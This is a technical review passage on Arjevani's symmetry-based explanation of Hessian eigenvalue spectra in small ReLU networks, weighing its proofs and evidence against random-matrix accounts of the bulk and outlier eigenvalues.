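The smallest worked case is a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units, two outputs and biases. It has 18 parameters, as many as the smallest network in Sagun, Bottou and LeCun's toy problem with two clusters. Arjevani first restricts the output biases to be equal, which gives a Hessian with 11 zero eigenvalues and three pairs of equal nonzero ones. Letting the output biases differ breaks the symmetry and adds one parameter. Because only one parameter is added, one eigenvalue of each pair must stay the same, while the other must stay the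 same or rise. One pair stays together and the other two split. The top pair becomes the two separate outliers that Sagun and colleagues had measured. In experiments with wider layers, the Adam optimizer kept finding copies of this small solution, and the extra units added only flat directions.

With $k$ clusters, he takes $k$ inputs, two hidden layers of $2k$ units and no biases, and gives explicit weights for the best classifier. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and equally long, all $k$ classes are interchangeable. The Hessian has $8k^2$ eigenvalues, of which $4k^2+4k$ are zero. Most of the others are of order $1/k$, and only about $2k$ stay away from zero as $k$ grows. With 15 clusters, there are 1,800 eigenvalues, of which 960 are zero and only about 30 are large. The top eigenvalue occurs $k-1$ times. Moving the centres to random positions splits it into $k-1$ outliers, which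 is why the number of outliers follows the number of classes. Fort and Ganguli's model has $K-1$ outliers because of the same kind of symmetry, since it assumes perpendicular mean gradients of equal length.

He also treats a single-output regression problem with Gaussian inputs, where the target is the sum of the ReLUs of the $d$ input coordinates. The network has two hidden layers of $d$ units. With $d=10$ it has 231 parameters, and 120 of the eigenvalues are zero at a family of perfect solutions. The other 111 take at most ten distinct values under a suitable metric on parameter space, with groups of 36 and 35, four groups of 9, and four single eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue grows like $d^2$. The other outliers grow like $d$, and their number is proportional to $d$.

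Arjevani uses these cases to dispute earlier explanations. A bulk and outliers appear even in networks with a handful of parameters, where a theory of large matrices doesn't apply. The large null space (the set of directions with zero eigenvalue) remains when samples outnumber parameters, and even when the loss averages over the whole data distribution, so the limited rank of the sample Gauss-Newton matrix can't explain it. In regression the number of outliers grows with the input dimension, so they can't all come from classes. Arjevani also objects that random-matrix accounts assume a random ensemble and so don't explain what determines the spectrum at a particular critical point.

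### How much of the account he proves

The multiplicities in the two-cluster and regression problems are proved. For $k$ clusters, he proves that the eigenvalues are small on a large subspace, but leaves part of the remaining calculation to the reader. His upper bounds are also loose at moderate sizes. With 15 clusters, the bounds are 2.1 for the small eigenvalues and 18 for the others.

The symmetric reference can also be far from the original problem. For $k$ random centres of length 1 in $k$ dimensions, the singular values of the matrix of centres spread from about 0 to 2 when $k$ is large, by the Marchenko-Pastur law. The nearest matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1 has singular values all equal to 1, so a typical centre has to move by about 55% of its length. Standard perturbation bounds give little information about a change this large, so the evidence that the top group splits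 into $k-1$ outliers is then mainly numerical. The reference is much closer when the input dimension is far larger than the number of classes. With 10 centres in 1,000 dimensions, the singular values lie between about 0.9 and 1.1.

In the regression solutions, every weight and bias of the second hidden layer is positive, so its ReLU units are active for every input and the layer is linear. Many of the zero eigenvalues therefore arise because, as in a linear network, inserting a matrix and its inverse leaves the output unchanged. Arjevani finds that replacing the ReLU with the smooth GELU removes many of these zeros, and that residual connections can do so too. Transformers commonly have residual connections and smooth activation functions, so their many near-zero eigenvalues need another explanation.

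His result for random initialization holds for much more general data. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers of $h$ units, two classes and cross-entropy loss, permuting the hidden units doesn't change the distribution of the initial weights. The *average* Hessian therefore has a single eigenvalue on a subspace of dimension $(h-1)^2$, and he bounds this eigenvalue by a constant divided by $h$. For the two clusters in the plane and $h=1{,}000$, the theorem implies that, with 95% probability, more than 85% of the roughly one million eigenvalues of a single random Hessian lie between 0 and 0.1. At most 0.7% are negative. The argument relies on large width and random weights, so it resembles the theories he criticizes. It also needs far more hidden units than inputs, and gives no result in the proportional limit if the two numbers are equal.

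His treatment of kinks matters when measuring a Hessian. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, so differentiation software ignores it. But when we average over a continuous distribution of inputs, the kinks contribute curvature. For example, if $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-w)$ and $x$ is standard Gaussian, the average of $f$ has second derivative $\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}e^{-w^2/2}$ with respect to $w$, or about 0.4 at $w=0$, while the software returns zero for every sample. So a measured Hessian of a ReLU network may not approach the Hessian of the expected loss, even with unlimited data. The missing terms are multiplied by the output errors, so they vanish at a perfect fit.

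For deeper networks he gives one detailed calculation and several previews. The detailed calculation is for a simplified AlexNet, a convolutional network, with a single channel per convolutional layer and no normalization or biases. The inputs are Gaussian noise and the target is again a sum of ReLUs. At the solutions he studies, every layer after the first acts linearly. For images of $10\times10$ pixels, the Hessian has 108 nonzero eigenvalues. One is of order $d^4$, where $d$ is the side length of the image, 8 are of order $d^2$, and 99 are of order 1. The preview for transformers covers one attention head that learns to add 1 or −1 to a number. Only three vectors of length $h$ are trainable, and the Hessian has three nonzero eigenvalues, whereas Meterez and colleagues measured thousands of outliers in a language model.

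The evidence on ordinary data comes from MNIST. In a ResNet-18, the features of different classes become increasingly interchangeable toward the last layers, which would produce an approximate symmetry inside the network even if the images have none. In a smaller network with three layers of weights, Arjevani computed the spectra of the last layer and of the last two layers. The eigenvalues formed narrow bands under an inner product (a way of measuring lengths and angles in parameter space) that respects the symmetry between the ten digits. Under the ordinary inner product, the bands spread into clusters.

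Narrow bands are weaker evidence for this account than they seem, because for any Hessian without negative eigenvalues we can choose an inner product that makes all the nonzero eigenvalues equal. The bands support the account only to the extent that the symmetry was chosen independently of the Hessian. The symmetry for the last layer came from the average features of each class, which is reasonable, but the symmetry for the last two layers also relied on a change of coordinates fitted to make it hold better.

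### What a random-matrix theorist can answer

The null-space objection invalidates Pennington and Bahri's model, but not calculations that keep the actual entries of the Jacobian, such as Pennington and Worah's. Random-weight theory can also produce outliers whose number grows with the input dimension, as in the ReLU network of Takeuchi and colleagues. The groups of nearly equal eigenvalues in that network come from the rotational symmetry of Gaussian inputs, so the calculation uses both random weights and symmetry.

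Many limit formulas are accurate for matrices with only a few hundred rows, but no limit theorem can explain why two eigenvalues of an 18-parameter network are exactly equal. Theories that follow training can derive some of the outliers at a particular critical point from the data and the current weights, but only in the simple models they can solve.

The spacings between eigenvalues don't show which of the two accounts is right. An intact symmetry would produce gaps of exactly zero, and Baskerville, Granziol and Keating saw no sign of them in small trained networks after removing the zero eigenvalues. But a small, irregular disturbance of the symmetry is enough to give the eigenvalues within a group the spacings of a random matrix. Symmetry could therefore determine the number and size of the groups, while randomness determines the spread within them.

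Neither account derives the power laws measured below the outliers in the spectra of image classifiers and language models. A symmetry account of a language model would also need a reference in which the tokens are interchangeable, but tokens differ enormously in frequency.
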